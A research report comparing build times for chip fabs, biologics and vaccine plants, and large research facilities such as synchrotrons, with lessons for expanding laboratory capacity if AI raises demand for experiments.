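Intel's project in Ohio has slipped much further than TSMC's, mostly for reasons unrelated to construction. In January 2022 Intel announced that it would spend $20 billion on two fabs near Columbus, with production to start in 2025. It broke ground that September. In February 2025 its head of manufacturing, Naga Chandrasekaran, told employees that the first fab would be finished in 2030 and start operating in 2030 or 2031, and that the second would start operating in 2032. He said Intel wanted to match its spending to demand and could speed up again if customers wanted the chips. That July, after heavy losses, Intel slowed the work further.

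Intel announced its Ohio fab as a three-to-four-year project, but it will take at least eight. Including it in a reference class raises the P80 for every new fab in the forecast, and whether it belongs there depends on the forecast's purpose. A forecaster estimating how soon a well-funded owner could finish a fab might reasonably leave it out, but one estimating how much capacity will exist in 2030 has to include it, because owners do run short of money or customers and cannot rule this out when they announce a project. TSMC's second Arizona fab shows that demand can delay a project or speed it up, since the company let the date slip and then brought it forward when customers wanted more chips.

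The same would apply to laboratories. If AI produces many experiments that funders consider worth running, fewer owners will have a reason to slow construction. But someone would still have to keep paying for the building through several years without results.

### Terafab

Elon Musk announced Terafab, a chip project of his companies SpaceX and Tesla, in Austin, Texas, in March 2026. He gave no schedule for construction or production, according to Texas Public Radio's *Elon Musk announces large-scale chip manufacturing project in Austin* (2026). The companies have since set dates, so the project's progress can soon be compared with the construction times of earlier fabs. Terafab has two sites, which news reports sometimes confuse.

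The smaller one, a research fab next to Tesla's factory in Austin, broke ground in April 2026, according to Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026), citing Reuters. On a conference call on October 20, Musk said he expected a working test chip from it in May or June 2027, 13 or 14 months after groundbreaking. That would be much faster than any average for a production fab. The chip would hold simple memory circuits of a kind that chipmakers commonly use to refine a new process. But a research fab can be useful with one set of machines and a few good wafers, so a test chip there would be little evidence of when a factory could produce in volume.

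The factory itself is planned for Grimes County, about 70 miles northwest of Houston. Its first phase will cost more than $16.8 billion and create 3,000 jobs, according to the state's announcement in BIC Magazine's *SpaceX announces expansion in Grimes County*. The Standard's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says* reports that Musk wants volume production there in the third or fourth quarter of 2028. He called the dates "very aggressive" and said only that meeting them was possible, which suggests a chance well below the 50% of a P50 estimate.

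Even the starting date is uncertain:

- The Spanish newspaper OKDIARIO's *Elon Musk empieza a construir la fábrica de chips más grande* dates the start of work to August 6, 2026, the day the companies presented their plans.
- Dodge Construction Network, which tracks American building projects, counts the first phase as an October start, according to Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026), a Hungarian report.
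- The local television station's report, KXXV's *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County*, gives a construction period from December 1, 2026 to the end of 2028, with the county still reviewing permit documents.

These dates probably refer to different stages of work, such as earthmoving in August and work on the building itself in December. The table applies past durations to the earliest and latest dates. It also includes TSMC's plans for a possible fab in neighbouring Brazos County, though the company has not committed to building there. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* reports that TSMC's application for the tax breaks gave 2027 for the start of construction and 2031 for commercial operation.

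| Past or planned duration | Months | If work began in August 2026 | If work began in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World average, 1990–2020 | 22 | June 2028 | October 2028 |
| US average, 2010s | 30 | February 2029 | June 2029 |
| TSMC, first Kumamoto fab | 32 | April 2029 | August 2029 |
| TSMC, first Arizona fab | 43 | March 2030 | July 2030 |
| TSMC, possible Texas fab | about 48 | August 2030 | December 2030 |

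Only the world average is compatible with Musk's target. The first two rows cover the time to the start of production, which may come well before volume production, so they are, if anything, too early. In its Texas plan, TSMC budgets most of the tools for 2030. That plan is probably too slow a comparison, because the company has other places to expand and may be in no hurry.

Terafab has some advantages over the earlier projects. Musk says that ASML, the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, and other toolmakers are speeding up deliveries. Intel joined in April and is providing its newest manufacturing process, according to *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The first phase may also be small. Its budget is well below the $25 billion to $35 billion that Tom's Hardware estimates for a single advanced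 production line of 20,000 wafers a month, and "volume production" might mean few wafers.

However, neither SpaceX nor Tesla has run an advanced chip factory, and they want to make processors, make memory and package the chips on one site, work that companies normally split between separate plants. TSMC might contribute its experience, but the companies have announced no agreement. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that Wei says TSMC would have to operate any fab it shared with Terafab, while Musk insists on running Terafab himself. Musk also has a history of missing his own deadlines.

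Exyte's phases show how fast Terafab would have to be built and equipped. If construction takes 24 months, as is usual in the United States, the builders will hand over the fab between August and December 2028, about when Musk wants volume production, with the tools still to be installed. If construction takes 13 months, as in Taiwan, and installing the tools takes the 9 to 11 months that TSMC expects at its second Arizona fab, volume production will begin between June and December 2028. To meet the target, Terafab would have to build in Texas at Taiwanese speed and then install its tools at a pace that TSMC has not yet achieved in the United States. Volume production is more likely to start in 2029 or 2030.

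## How long does a biologics plant take in ordinary times?

A biologics plant uses living cells to make medicines such as antibodies and many vaccines. It can't sell them until a regulator approves both the medicine and the plant, whereas a fab can sell its chips as soon as enough of them work.

The cells grow in bioreactors, tanks that keep them warm, fed and supplied with oxygen. Filters and separation columns then purify the protein the cells make, which gives the "drug substance". Filling machines put this into vials or syringes under sterile conditions to make the "drug product". Every step needs clean utilities, meaning very pure water, steam and filtered air.

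Much of the building only supports these steps. In a study of Canadian plants published in the trade magazine BioProcess International, an engineering firm estimated that manufacturing takes up a quarter of the floor space in a medicine plant, compared with 40 to 60 percent in a plant outside GMP. Offices, storerooms, test laboratories and machinery fill the rest. Each class of cleanroom also needs its own air handling, and only a few approved suppliers sell the grade of steel that may touch the product.

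### Why a finished plant has nothing to sell

Once the equipment is in, staff take it through installation, operational and performance qualification. Companies seem to seldom publish how long each takes. Staff then do engineering runs, which are practice batches on the full-size equipment, and complete the technology transfer from the site that developed the process. Next, they make the validation batches. Each takes weeks, because the cells have to multiply from a small frozen sample until they fill the tank. Finally, the regulator reviews the results and may inspect the plant. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally does this when a company applies to sell a particular medicine, so a plant without a product would not normally get this review.

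Verdict, a business news site, estimates that ordering key equipment takes about 18 months, installing it takes at least another year, and transferring a single product can take up to two years. Done one after another, these steps could take 54 months or more, so owners try to start the transfer while crews are still installing equipment.

The testing costs little compared with the plant. Another firm in the Canadian study put initial validation at about 5 percent of the cost of the building and process equipment. But the testing comes near the end of the project, so an expensive plant earns nothing until the testing is finished.

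### Estimates from two years to ten

The shortest estimates come from people who build or own plants. The engineering firms in the Canadian study are paid to design them. Bush (2006), in *Interphex 2006 Coverage*, reported a talk by a sales executive at Cytovance Biologics, which was finishing a $12.5 million plant to make medicines mainly for early clinical trials. Samsung Biologics, a South Korean company that makes medicines for other firms, described its own record in *Accelerating Biomanufacturing Facility Readiness* (Pharma's Almanac, 2025).

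The longest estimates come from arguments about moving drug production to the United States. In *The Biopharmaceutical Supply Chain and COVID-19*, Pritchett (2020) spoke for PhRMA, the American drug industry's main lobby group. Pharma Manufacturing's *Editor’s (re)View* cites an estimate between the two extremes, and argues against a proposed tariff because it would give companies only about a year to move.

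| Source | What it times | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| BioProcess International | Construction to start-up | 18–36 months |
| Bush | Groundbreaking to the end of validation, small plant | 24–25 months (expected) |
| Pharma's Almanac | Groundbreaking to "full completion" | 36 months at most |
| Pharma Manufacturing | Building a commercial plant from scratch | 2–5 years |
| Pritchett | Building a plant, securing supplies and complying with regulations | 5–10 years |
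| Verdict | Moving drug production back to the US on a meaningful scale | 7–10 years |

Much of the spread comes from what each estimate includes, and the last row doesn't describe a single plant. Plant size also contributes, since the largest bioreactor at Cytovance held 500 litres, while a big commercial plant may have a dozen 15,000-litre tanks.

The figure of five to ten years has had the most influence on policy. The White House's *Executive Order 14293* (2025) uses it to argue for lighter regulation of drug plants, and attributes it only to "industry estimates". The figure goes back at least to July 2020, when Pritchett used it to argue against forcing companies to manufacture in the United States. She gave no source, and another of her slides says "5 years or more". An opinion article in The Washington Times (2020) opposed such a rule that same month and claimed that one plant can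 take more than a decade. PhRMA repeated five to ten years in the later debate over tariffs, according to pharmaphorum's *How Trump's pharma tariffs will hurt industry and patients alike*.

The White House probably took the number from PhRMA, though the order doesn't mention PhRMA. A long estimate helped both, because PhRMA wanted to show that companies could not move quickly and the White House wanted to show that regulation was slowing them down. The lower end is still plausible if the count runs from the decision to build until the first sale. Verdict's three steps add up to four and a half years, excluding design and permits. Reaching ten years would take a further delay, such as a long wait for a product or for customers.

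### Samsung Biologics

Samsung says it has built five plants in 14 years, none of which took more than three years from groundbreaking to full completion. Its text gives dates only for Plant 5, so we have only the company's word for the other four. Construction of Plant 5 began in early 2023, and partial operations began in April 2025. Samsung counts this as 24 months, its fastest yet, although a start in January would make it 27. The 24 months run only to partial operations, so they can't be compared directly with the three years to full completion.

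Even so, it is quick for a plant with twelve 15,000-litre bioreactors. Samsung attributes the speed largely to starting qualification before the building was ready. Staff tested equipment at the company's older campus as soon as it arrived, then moved it into Plant 5 when space opened up. They made the move under change control, a documented procedure for showing that a change has not invalidated earlier test results, and repeated only a few tests. Suppliers ran the acceptance tests, a job Samsung's own specialists had done for Plants 3 and 4. The company also released the plant area by area, starting with support areas such as the rooms where the cells' liquid feed is prepared, so that engineering runs could start before the rest was finished.

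Those runs began five months earlier than at Plant 4A, which is the clearest sign that experience helped. But Samsung saved part of that time because it had a working campus nearby, which a company building its first plant would not have. Samsung's older plants each followed a different validation plan, and moving a product between them often meant extra testing. Plant 5 is the first of four plants that are meant to share one validation plan, so any further benefit from repetition should appear in the next three.

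### Fujifilm in Holly Springs

Another contract manufacturer, Fujifilm Biotechnologies, has a better-documented plant in Holly Springs, North Carolina. Wake County's *$1.2 Billion FUJIFILM Corporation investment* dates the announcement to March 2021. The trade magazine GEN reported the groundbreaking that October, when Fujifilm expected to begin operations in spring 2025.

| Step | Earlier target | Actual or latest date |
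|---|---|---|
| Announcement | | March 2021 |
| Groundbreaking | | October 2021 |
| Opening ceremony | | September 2025 |
| Start of operations | spring 2025 | late 2025 (expected at the opening) |
| Filling line | at the opening | early 2027 (planned) |
| Finished goods | 2026 | after the filling line (planned) |

Opening ceremonies are a poor end point for measuring build times because a plant may not be fully operational by then. Fujifilm Biotechnologies held the ceremony for its North Carolina plant 47 months after groundbreaking, but Pharma Manufacturing's *Fujifilm Biotechnologies opens $3.2B cell culture manufacturing site in North Carolina* (2025) reports that the plant had not started operating. Amgen's plant in the same town was not fully operational at its ceremony either, according to Amgen's *North Carolina Ribbon Cutting Marks Important Milestone in Expansion* (2025).

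If Fujifilm's plant began operating in December 2025, it took 50 months from groundbreaking instead of the planned 42 or so, an overrun of about 19 percent. The drug product (filling) line seems to have slipped further. The company's opening release (Fujifilm Biotechnologies, 2025) described the site as covering both drug substance and drug product, but by July 2026 the company was promising a drug product line for early 2027, almost six years after the project was announced.

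The budget seems to have held up better. GEN gave the cost as at least $2 billion, and ENR's *$3.2B Pharma Project Offers Rx for Rapid Facility Replication* puts the first phase at $2 billion, though both are round numbers. The $3.2 billion in the headlines includes a second phase. ENR also reports nearly 13 million hours of on-site work by June 2025, well under half of what a large fab needs. Yet the plant took longer to reach its opening ceremony than TSMC's first Arizona fab did to reach volume production, so the amount of labour can't be the main reason biologics plants are slow.

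Fujifilm designed Holly Springs to closely resemble its plant in Hillerød, Denmark. GEN describes the company carrying modules over from Denmark, while ENR describes Holly Springs as the model for a Danish copy, so each project probably used parts of the other's design. Work on an expansion at Hillerød began in March 2021. European Pharmaceutical Manufacturer's *FUJIFILM Biotechnologies opening new quality control laboratory in Denmark* (2026) says the site went from six to twelve 20,000-litre bioreactors in late 2024. If this was the same project, adding six bioreactors to an existing site took about 44 months. Sharing a design did not make either plant quick to build, perhaps because the two projects overlapped and neither team could learn from a finished plant.

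The second phase at Holly Springs is a better test, because many of the same people are building it. It adds eight 20,000-litre bioreactors to the first eight. Jacobs, the contractor, told ENR that changes such as casting the floor openings along with the slab had saved four months in the first 10 percent of the work, but this is the contractor's own claim, made when the job had barely started. In July 2026 Fujifilm brought the opening forward by six months to late in its 2027 financial year, probably early 2028, but gave rising demand as the reason.

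If it meets that date, the second phase will have taken three to four years from its announcement in 2024, compared with four and a half for the first. It has the same number of tanks and costs $1.2 billion, compared with $2 billion for the first. But it's an easier project, with less than half the floor area, no new site to prepare and no separate filling building, so experience explains only part of the difference. At both companies, having built a similar plant before seems to save months rather than years.

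### Steel tanks and plastic bags

Large plants mostly grow cells in stainless-steel tanks, which staff have to clean and sterilise between batches. Single-use bioreactors hold the cells in a disposable sterile plastic bag. They need less piping for steam and cleaning fluids and less validation of cleaning, which should make fit-out and qualification faster.

It is hard to say how much time disposable equipment saves without two similar plants to compare. In 2006, Cytovance expected to finish its plant in about two years while using disposable equipment only where the industry already trusted it, to avoid exposing customers to unnecessary risk. The plant was small, which may explain the short schedule better than the choice of equipment does.

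Costs are also hard to compare. European Pharmaceutical Manufacturer's *FUJIFILM Biotechnologies unveils biomanufacturing expansion in the UK* describes a single-use plant at Teesside with up to 19,000 litres of capacity, slightly less than one tank at Holly Springs. Fujifilm spent about £400 million there, or £21,000 per litre, but this included a development laboratory almost as large as the plant. The first phase at Holly Springs cost $12,500 per litre, including the filling building. A small steel plant would probably also cost more per litre than a large one, so the difference is weak evidence about the cost of single-use equipment.

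The bags at Teesside hold at most 5,000 litres, so matching the first phase at Holly Springs would take 32 of them. They suit small batches and frequent changes of product, so they are more useful for research and early trials than for supplying a popular medicine.

### FDA PreCheck and the plants announced since 2025

In August 2025, according to BioPharma Dive, the FDA responded to the executive order by announcing a programme called PreCheck. It has two phases. In the first, before a plant operates, the FDA gives technical advice and reviews a file about the facility that isn't tied to any one medicine. In the second, when the company applies to sell a product, the FDA and the company meet to settle problems with the plant early. The FDA hopes to catch faults before they delay an approval, but it does not guarantee a faster review or a favourable inspection.

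The FDA received more than 80 requests to join its PreCheck pilot and in June 2026 chose seven plants, including Holly Springs and others belonging to Eli Lilly and Regeneron. The industry had called the idea welcome but insufficient, according to BioSpace's *Eli Lilly and Regeneron among 7 companies picked for FDA PreCheck pilot*. PreCheck can shorten only the regulatory steps, not an 18-month wait for equipment. Its results will also be hard to interpret, because the FDA prioritized experienced companies with fast schedules, whose plants might have opened sooner than most anyway.

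Drug companies have pledged more than $480 billion over the next 4 to 10 years, with 22 new manufacturing sites, according to Think Global Health's *Tracking Pharma's Progress on U.S. Onshoring*. AstraZeneca expects two plants to be operational in 2029, according to Pharmaceutical Market Europe (2025), and Regeneron plans to put $2 billion into a site in New York. These are still plans, but Merck broke ground on a $3 billion plant in Elkton, Virginia, in October 2025.

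Even groundbreaking dates may be less informative than usual for these projects. In September 2025 President Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on imported medicines, with an exemption for companies that had started building in the United States (BioPharm International, 2025). The exemption gives companies a reason to break ground before their designs or equipment orders are ready. Plants started this way could show long construction times even if the work went no more slowly than before.

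### What a research laboratory can skip

A laboratory that makes nothing for patients can skip the validation batches, the formal technology transfer and the FDA's approval. It also avoids many of the daily rules described in the Canadian study, such as keeping at least two operators in every room and handling only one batch in a room at a time. The engineering firm that gave 18 to 36 months for a medicine plant gave 6 to 12 months for a plant without GMP. This suggests dropping GMP could save a year or two, but non-GMP plants also tend to be simpler, so GMP can't explain the whole difference.

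By Verdict's estimates, a laboratory that needed the same kind of equipment could skip the two years of technology transfer, but would still have to wait 18 months for the equipment and spend a year installing it. Laboratories that make material for clinical trials, or that test medicines before release, still come under GMP, but the last stage can be short for them. Fujifilm finished building a 2,000-square-metre testing laboratory at Hillerød in March 2026, passed an inspection by the Danish regulator, and planned to start work there in May.

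## How was vaccine capacity expanded so quickly during COVID-19?

A new biologics plant usually takes at least 18 months to build, and longer to win approval. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans received their first vaccine doses on December 14, 2020, less than a year after the country reported its first cases. By the end of March 2021, vaccine makers had released 226 million doses in the United States. They did this mainly by switching existing plants to the new vaccines and adding production lines at existing sites. A British vaccine plant begun on bare ground in 2020 never opened.

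The US government ran its effort through Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its defence and health departments announced in May 2020. By mid-March 2021 the departments had committed at least $20 billion, mostly to six companies with candidate vaccines, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021).

### Planned and delivered doses

GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) gives the goal as 300 million doses, "with initial doses available by January 2021". The January date applied only to the first doses, but officials encouraged people to expect far more. Michigan Public (2021) reports that Moncef Slaoui, the programme's scientific head, said at a press conference that he was confident of "a few hundred million doses" by the end of 2020. John Avellanet, a manufacturing consultant outside the programme, called that "a fantasy". Axios' *Federal watchdog finds lack of data, resources impede COVID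 response* (2021) also describes the promise as 300 million doses by January.

| Date of count | Doses | Target |
|---|---|---|
| December 30, 2020 | 12.4 million shipped | 300 million by January, on the stricter reading |
| January 31, 2021 | 63.7 million released | 200 million from Pfizer and Moderna by March 31 |
| March 29, 2021 | 226 million released | 200 million from Pfizer and Moderna by March 31 |

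A released dose has passed its quality checks but may still be in a warehouse. The March figure includes Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, but that made up only about 5 million of the doses distributed by then, so Pfizer and Moderna seem to have met their March target.

The first doses therefore arrived on time, but increasing production took longer than promised. Companies released an average of 8 million doses a week until mid-February and 24 million a week from late February. At the later rate, they would have reached 300 million around April 20, about 11 months after the programme began. That is at least three months late on the stricter reading of the goal, but much faster than anyone could have built and approved a new plant.

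GAO reported that the government expected 487 million doses by the end of May, including 87 million from Johnson & Johnson. Johnson & Johnson fell far short because of contamination at a plant in Baltimore. States and other authorities had received a little over 21 million of its doses, according to KEYT's *No shipments of J&J’s Covid-19 vaccine have gone out from the government*, a CNN report from 2021.

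### What was redirected and what was new

Most of the world's vaccine plants were already busy before the pandemic, according to experts GAO interviewed, so companies had to take capacity from other products or create more. Pfizer supplied the American market from its own plants. The other five companies hired contract manufacturers to make at least the drug substance. New construction was mostly to extend existing sites. Pfizer added two lines for filling vials at one of its plants, the contractor Catalent planned another filling line, and the US Army Corps of Engineers oversaw the addition of two production suites at a third company's site.

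Two European sites show how long the expansion of vaccine capacity took. Both make messenger RNA (mRNA), the active ingredient of the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines. Enzymes assemble mRNA in a tank, so staff don't have to spend weeks growing cells for each batch.

| | BioNTech, Marburg | Lonza for Moderna, Visp |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase or contract | September 2020 | May 2020 |
| First production | early February 2021 | January 2021 |
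| Approval or licence | March 2021 | March 2021 |
| Months to first production | about 5 | about 8 |
| Months to approval | about 6 | about 10 |

On September 17, 2020, the German company BioNTech agreed to buy Novartis's Marburg plant. The plant already had a GMP certificate (BioNTech, 2020), equipment for making both drug substance and drug product, and 300 experienced staff (BioPharma-Reporter, *BioNTech acquires German manufacturing site to boost COVID-19 vaccine production*, 2020). It began producing mRNA in early February 2021, according to Fierce Pharma's *BioNTech nabs EU approval for former Novartis plant*. By the time the European Medicines Agency (EMA) approved the site, BioNTech had 400 people there, half of them working shifts around the clock, and expected to deliver the first batches in the second half of April.

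Each batch held enough mRNA for about eight million doses, so BioNTech's target of 250 million doses in the first half of 2021 required only about 31 good batches. Partners filled the vials, so the Marburg plant only had to make the vaccine and ship it in bulk.

Lonza, a Swiss contract manufacturer, signed a ten-year agreement with Moderna in May 2020 and installed three lines in its new Ibex complex at Visp, each able to make the active ingredient for 100 million doses a year. Production began eight months after the contract was signed. Most of the building's shell had almost certainly been built before the contract, because design, equipment and fit-out would have taken most of those eight months.

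Even so, the lines were late. Lonza had told BioProcess International that all three would start before the end of 2020. The first started in January 2021, and it was the only one fully operational when the Swiss regulator licensed Ibex in March (Swissmedic, 2021). Lonza (2021) said in late April that the other two had also started.

That month Lonza and Moderna agreed to add three more lines in the same complex, which they expected to be operational in early 2022. Bionity's *Lonza and Moderna Enter New Agreement to Double Drug Substance Production* says Lonza was confident its experience would speed up the work. The new lines were still planned to take at least eight months, compared with 10 or 11 for the first three. Experience may have saved a little time, but Lonza had to hire staff and obtain equipment again.

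### How governments and companies saved time

A vaccine maker normally waits for good trial results before paying for large-scale production. The US government removed much of that wait through at-risk spending, which means paying for capacity before knowing whether it will be needed. The Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* says the government supported manufacturing capacity for vaccines that might not prove safe or effective.

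The first production contracts covered 100 million doses from each of the six companies, so the government could reach 300 million even if half of them failed. Five companies received payments for reaching milestones, whether or not the FDA had authorised their vaccine. Moderna could also earn an extra $3 a dose, on top of $12.25, if the FDA authorised its vaccine by the end of January 2021. The government promised the sixth company, Pfizer, $1.95 billion for 100 million doses but would pay only for authorised doses on delivery, so Pfizer risked its own money in return for a guaranteed buyer.

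By late March 2021 the FDA had authorised three of the six vaccines. Sanofi, which had a $1.8 billion contract, had delayed large-scale production because of its early trial results. The government could cancel such contracts, but usually had to pay for work already done.

Companies also ran trials and scale-up in parallel, which mainly shortened vaccine development. One company told GAO that it took three weeks to review its data and start moving to the final phase of trials, which might normally take six months. Every company that had begun the final phase by January 2021 did so before finishing the first phase. All six companies could draw on earlier work with the same type of vaccine, and one skipped some animal safety studies because it had already done more than ten on similar vaccines.

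The wait for supplies was harder to shorten. Staff at one plant said they waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that used to ship within a week. Under the Defense Production Act, the US government can give a contract a priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill it before unrated orders. By December 2020 the government had given priority ratings to 18 supply contracts for the vaccine companies, and by March 2021 most of the companies said shortages were no longer delaying production.

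A priority rating moves one buyer up the queue without adding to the supply. Officials told GAO that the ratings had started to crowd out makers of other medicines, including the seasonal flu vaccine. Johnson & Johnson representatives warned that ratings could also lead companies to stockpile supplies they didn't need. The health department blamed the shortages mainly on worldwide demand, which was probably the main cause, but the ratings still determined which buyers went short.

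Government staff helped at several stages. The Army Corps of Engineers worked with state and local authorities to help manufacturers obtain permits, and the State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians who installed, tested and certified equipment. These measures shortened construction, fit-out and qualification. To help production ramp up faster, the defence department lent 16 people to two plants as quality-control staff until the owners could hire their own. All six companies except Pfizer, which had taken no development money, also let officials into their plants to watch for problems.

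Regulators shortened the last stage, regulatory review. The EMA used a rolling review for BioNTech's vaccine, assessing data as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete application. The FDA issued emergency authorisations after researchers had followed trial participants for about two months. For the Marburg plant, the EMA only had to approve a change to a vaccine it had already assessed. BioNTech planned to make its validation batches and submit the data in February and March (BioNTech, 2021), and it received approval before the end of March.

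### Emergent's plant in Baltimore

Emergent BioSolutions' Bayview plant in Baltimore started production even faster than Marburg. On May 24, 2020, the government awarded Emergent a $628 million contract to support production of the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines. The plant began its first commercial batches for AstraZeneca two months later, in late July.

But Emergent had not fixed faults that inspectors had found before it signed the contract, according to *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a staff report from the US House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. In April 2020 the FDA found that employees lacked training for their tasks and that the plant did not separate its work areas well enough to prevent contamination. In June the FDA told Emergent that it did not consider the plant ready for commercial production. Emergent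 told the government that summer that most of its temporary staff had little or no pharmaceutical experience.

In October and November, microbes spoiled seven batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine. AstraZeneca sent in its own team, which blamed the contamination partly on poor cleaning. In March 2021, Johnson & Johnson found that a batch of its vaccine had been contaminated with AstraZeneca's. The government ended AstraZeneca production at the plant and paused Johnson & Johnson's until the summer. The plant continued to lose doses after it restarted.

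| Doses from Bayview | What happened to them |
|---|---|
| About 240 million | Destroyed over quality failures in late 2020 and early 2021 |
| About 60 million | Expired in quarantine |
| About 90 million | Abandoned or rejected after the restart |
| About 135 million | Found unusable in 2022 |
| More than 180 million | Released by the FDA |

Only about a quarter of these doses were usable. The losses include doses that were never finished because staff abandoned the batches partway through production.

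The subcommittee's chairman was a Democrat, and its report criticises the Trump administration for awarding the contract, but foreign regulators reached similar conclusions about the plant. *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a later statement from the subcommittee, quotes the European Union, Canada and South Africa, which all found in early 2022 that the plant did not meet their standards.

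Borrowed staff did not solve the problem. Some of the defence department's quality-control staff were working at Emergent when the two vaccines mixed. The plant needed experienced people throughout, and they were scarce everywhere. Staff at another vaccine plant told GAO that they struggled to fill middle and senior management posts, including those responsible for quality.

Materials were scarce too. At least one plant had trouble getting chemicals, reagents and the bags for its single-use bioreactors. A plant that uses these bioreactors can't keep producing without a steady supply of bags.

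### The British centre and the surplus

The British government started planning for a pandemic before COVID-19. In 2018 it pledged £66 million for the Vaccines Manufacturing and Innovation Centre (VMIC) in Oxfordshire, which three universities had founded. The centre was originally due to open in 2022, according to Chemistry World. When the pandemic came, the government awarded it a further £131 million to expand it and finish it sooner (Duckett, *UK’s state-backed vaccine manufacturing centre sold*). The finished centre was meant to supply up to 70 million doses within six months of a new outbreak, according to BioProcess International.

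The project suffered "significant delays and cost over-runs", according to evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). Its backers decided to end it in late 2021, and the unfinished centre was sold to Catalent in April 2022. The centre was originally due to open in 2022, so the delays were presumably measured against the faster emergency timetable of 2020.

Public funding had reached almost £215 million by then, and Catalent expected to spend up to £120 million more. The total of up to £335 million would be about five times the first pledge, but that ratio is a poor measure of the overrun because the government had enlarged the project and the pledge never covered the whole cost.

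The government justified the sale by saying that private companies could now make enough COVID-19 vaccine, according to BioPharma-Reporter's *Catalent buys UK vaccine manufacturing centre* (2022). In other words, existing plants had met the demand before the new one was ready. Catalent later delayed the project. The Press and Journal reports that Ian McCubbin, who had advised the government's Vaccine Taskforce, told MPs that mothballing the centre was a mistake. His criticism is reasonable if the centre was meant to prepare for the next pandemic, since a reserve plant will always look unnecessary between outbreaks.

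Some capacity that had worked well was also no longer needed. Moderna (2023) announced that it would wind down production of the ingredient for its COVID-19 vaccine at Visp in the third quarter of that year because the market had shrunk. The first line there had been running for less than three years. Moderna planned to meet the remaining demand from its own plant in Massachusetts. It was also building new plants in Britain, Canada and Australia, so a surplus in one country evidently did not remove the case for building in another.

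### What laboratories could copy

At-risk spending would be the easiest of the methods used to expand vaccine capacity for laboratories to copy. Suppose a funder takes nine months to review proposals for new laboratories, and the instruments take 18 months to arrive. If the funder orders the instruments when it receives the proposals, they arrive nine months after approval instead of 18. But if ten proposals each need $5 million of instruments and the funder approves six, it has spent $20 million on instruments for projects it rejected. It would waste less on common instruments, which other laboratories could use, than on custom ones. The laboratories would open sooner only if they would otherwise be waiting for instruments rather than buildings.

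A guaranteed buyer would be harder to arrange. A government can count vaccine doses and pay for each one, and it could pay for a large number of standard tests in a similar way. Such a contract is difficult to write for open-ended research because nobody can specify the result in advance.

Redirecting existing capacity worked because one product mattered more than nearly everything else. A funder could do the same for an urgent problem, for example by giving research on one disease priority at suitable laboratories. But if AI increased the number of experiments worth running in every field, moving laboratories from one field to another would not increase total capacity. Priority ratings would have the same limitation, since they can't speed up everyone's order.

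The vaccine makers also knew what they were making, so BioNTech could give Marburg's staff a working process and Lonza could install several copies of the same production line. Laboratories that run standard protocols on standard machines could expand in this way. A group developing a new instrument has no finished process to copy, so extra money and staff would probably save it less time.

Fast expansion would also need experienced staff. Marburg started with 300 and added about 100 people, while Emergent relied heavily on temporary workers with little training. Johnson & Johnson found the contamination at Emergent when it tested the vaccine. Most research laboratories have no customer who checks every result, so a laboratory that expanded with inexperienced staff could produce bad data for a long time before anyone noticed.

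## How long do synchrotrons, neutron sources and other large research machines take?

A synchrotron sends electrons around a ring at nearly the speed of light. Magnets bend the electrons' path, which makes them give off intense X-rays that researchers use to study the structure of matter. A spallation neutron source fires protons at a heavy metal target to knock out neutrons. These travel deep into a sample and can reveal light atoms and magnetism that X-rays tend to miss.

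One machine supplies many experiments at once. Its X-rays or neutrons travel along separate channels, called beamlines, to instruments where visiting researchers ("users") place their samples. No company sells these machines as a standard product, so the builders have to design much of the equipment themselves and order parts that few suppliers can make.

### The critical decisions and the baseline

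The U.S. Department of Energy's Office of Science pays for many of the large American machines. Each goes through the department's five critical decisions: mission need (CD-0), choice of concept (CD-1), baseline (CD-2), start of construction (CD-3) and completion (CD-4). The baseline sets the cost, the completion date and the minimum performance of the finished machine, such as the energy an accelerator must reach.

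The Department of Energy generally approves a new baseline for a project that can't meet its current one, according to GAO's review of the Office of Science, *Department of Energy* (2008).

The National Synchrotron Light Source II (NSLS-II), on Long Island in New York, passed CD-0 in August 2005, CD-1 in July 2007, CD-2 in January 2008, CD-3 in January 2009 and CD-4 in March 2015. The department set the baseline (CD-2) 29 months after agreeing that it needed the machine (CD-0).

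### Eight machines

In the table, "approved" means CD-0 for the Department of Energy's machines, the choice of site for the European Spallation Source, and national approval for China's High Energy Photon Source. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile is a telescope, so it has no beam. Its approval date is for construction, which leaves out years of design. LCLS-II, an X-ray laser in California, and the new ring of the Advanced Photon Source near Chicago are upgrades that reuse existing tunnels.

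| Machine | Approved | Construction began | First beam | First users | Baseline cost | Final or latest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spallation Neutron Source, US | 1996 | 1999 | 2006 | 2007 | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion |
| NSLS-II, US | 2005 | 2009 | 2014 | July 2015 | $912 million | $912 million |
| LCLS-II, US (upgrade) | 2010 | 2016 | 2023 (X-rays) | late 2023 | $1.0 billion | $1.1 billion |
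| Advanced Photon Source, US (upgrade) | 2010 | 2019 | 2024 | 2024 | $815 million | $815 million |
| Rubin Observatory, Chile | 2014 | 2014 | April 2025 (test images) | October 2025 (handover to operators) | $473 million | $571 million |
| High Energy Photon Source, China | 2017 | 2019 | 2024 | end of 2025 (planned) | about 4.8 billion yuan | — |
| European Spallation Source, Sweden | 2009 | 2014 | January 2027 (planned) | early 2028 (planned) | €1.84 billion | about €3.5 billion |
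| China Spallation Neutron Source, phase II | — | 2024 | March 2026 (one beamline) | 2029 (planned completion) | — | — |

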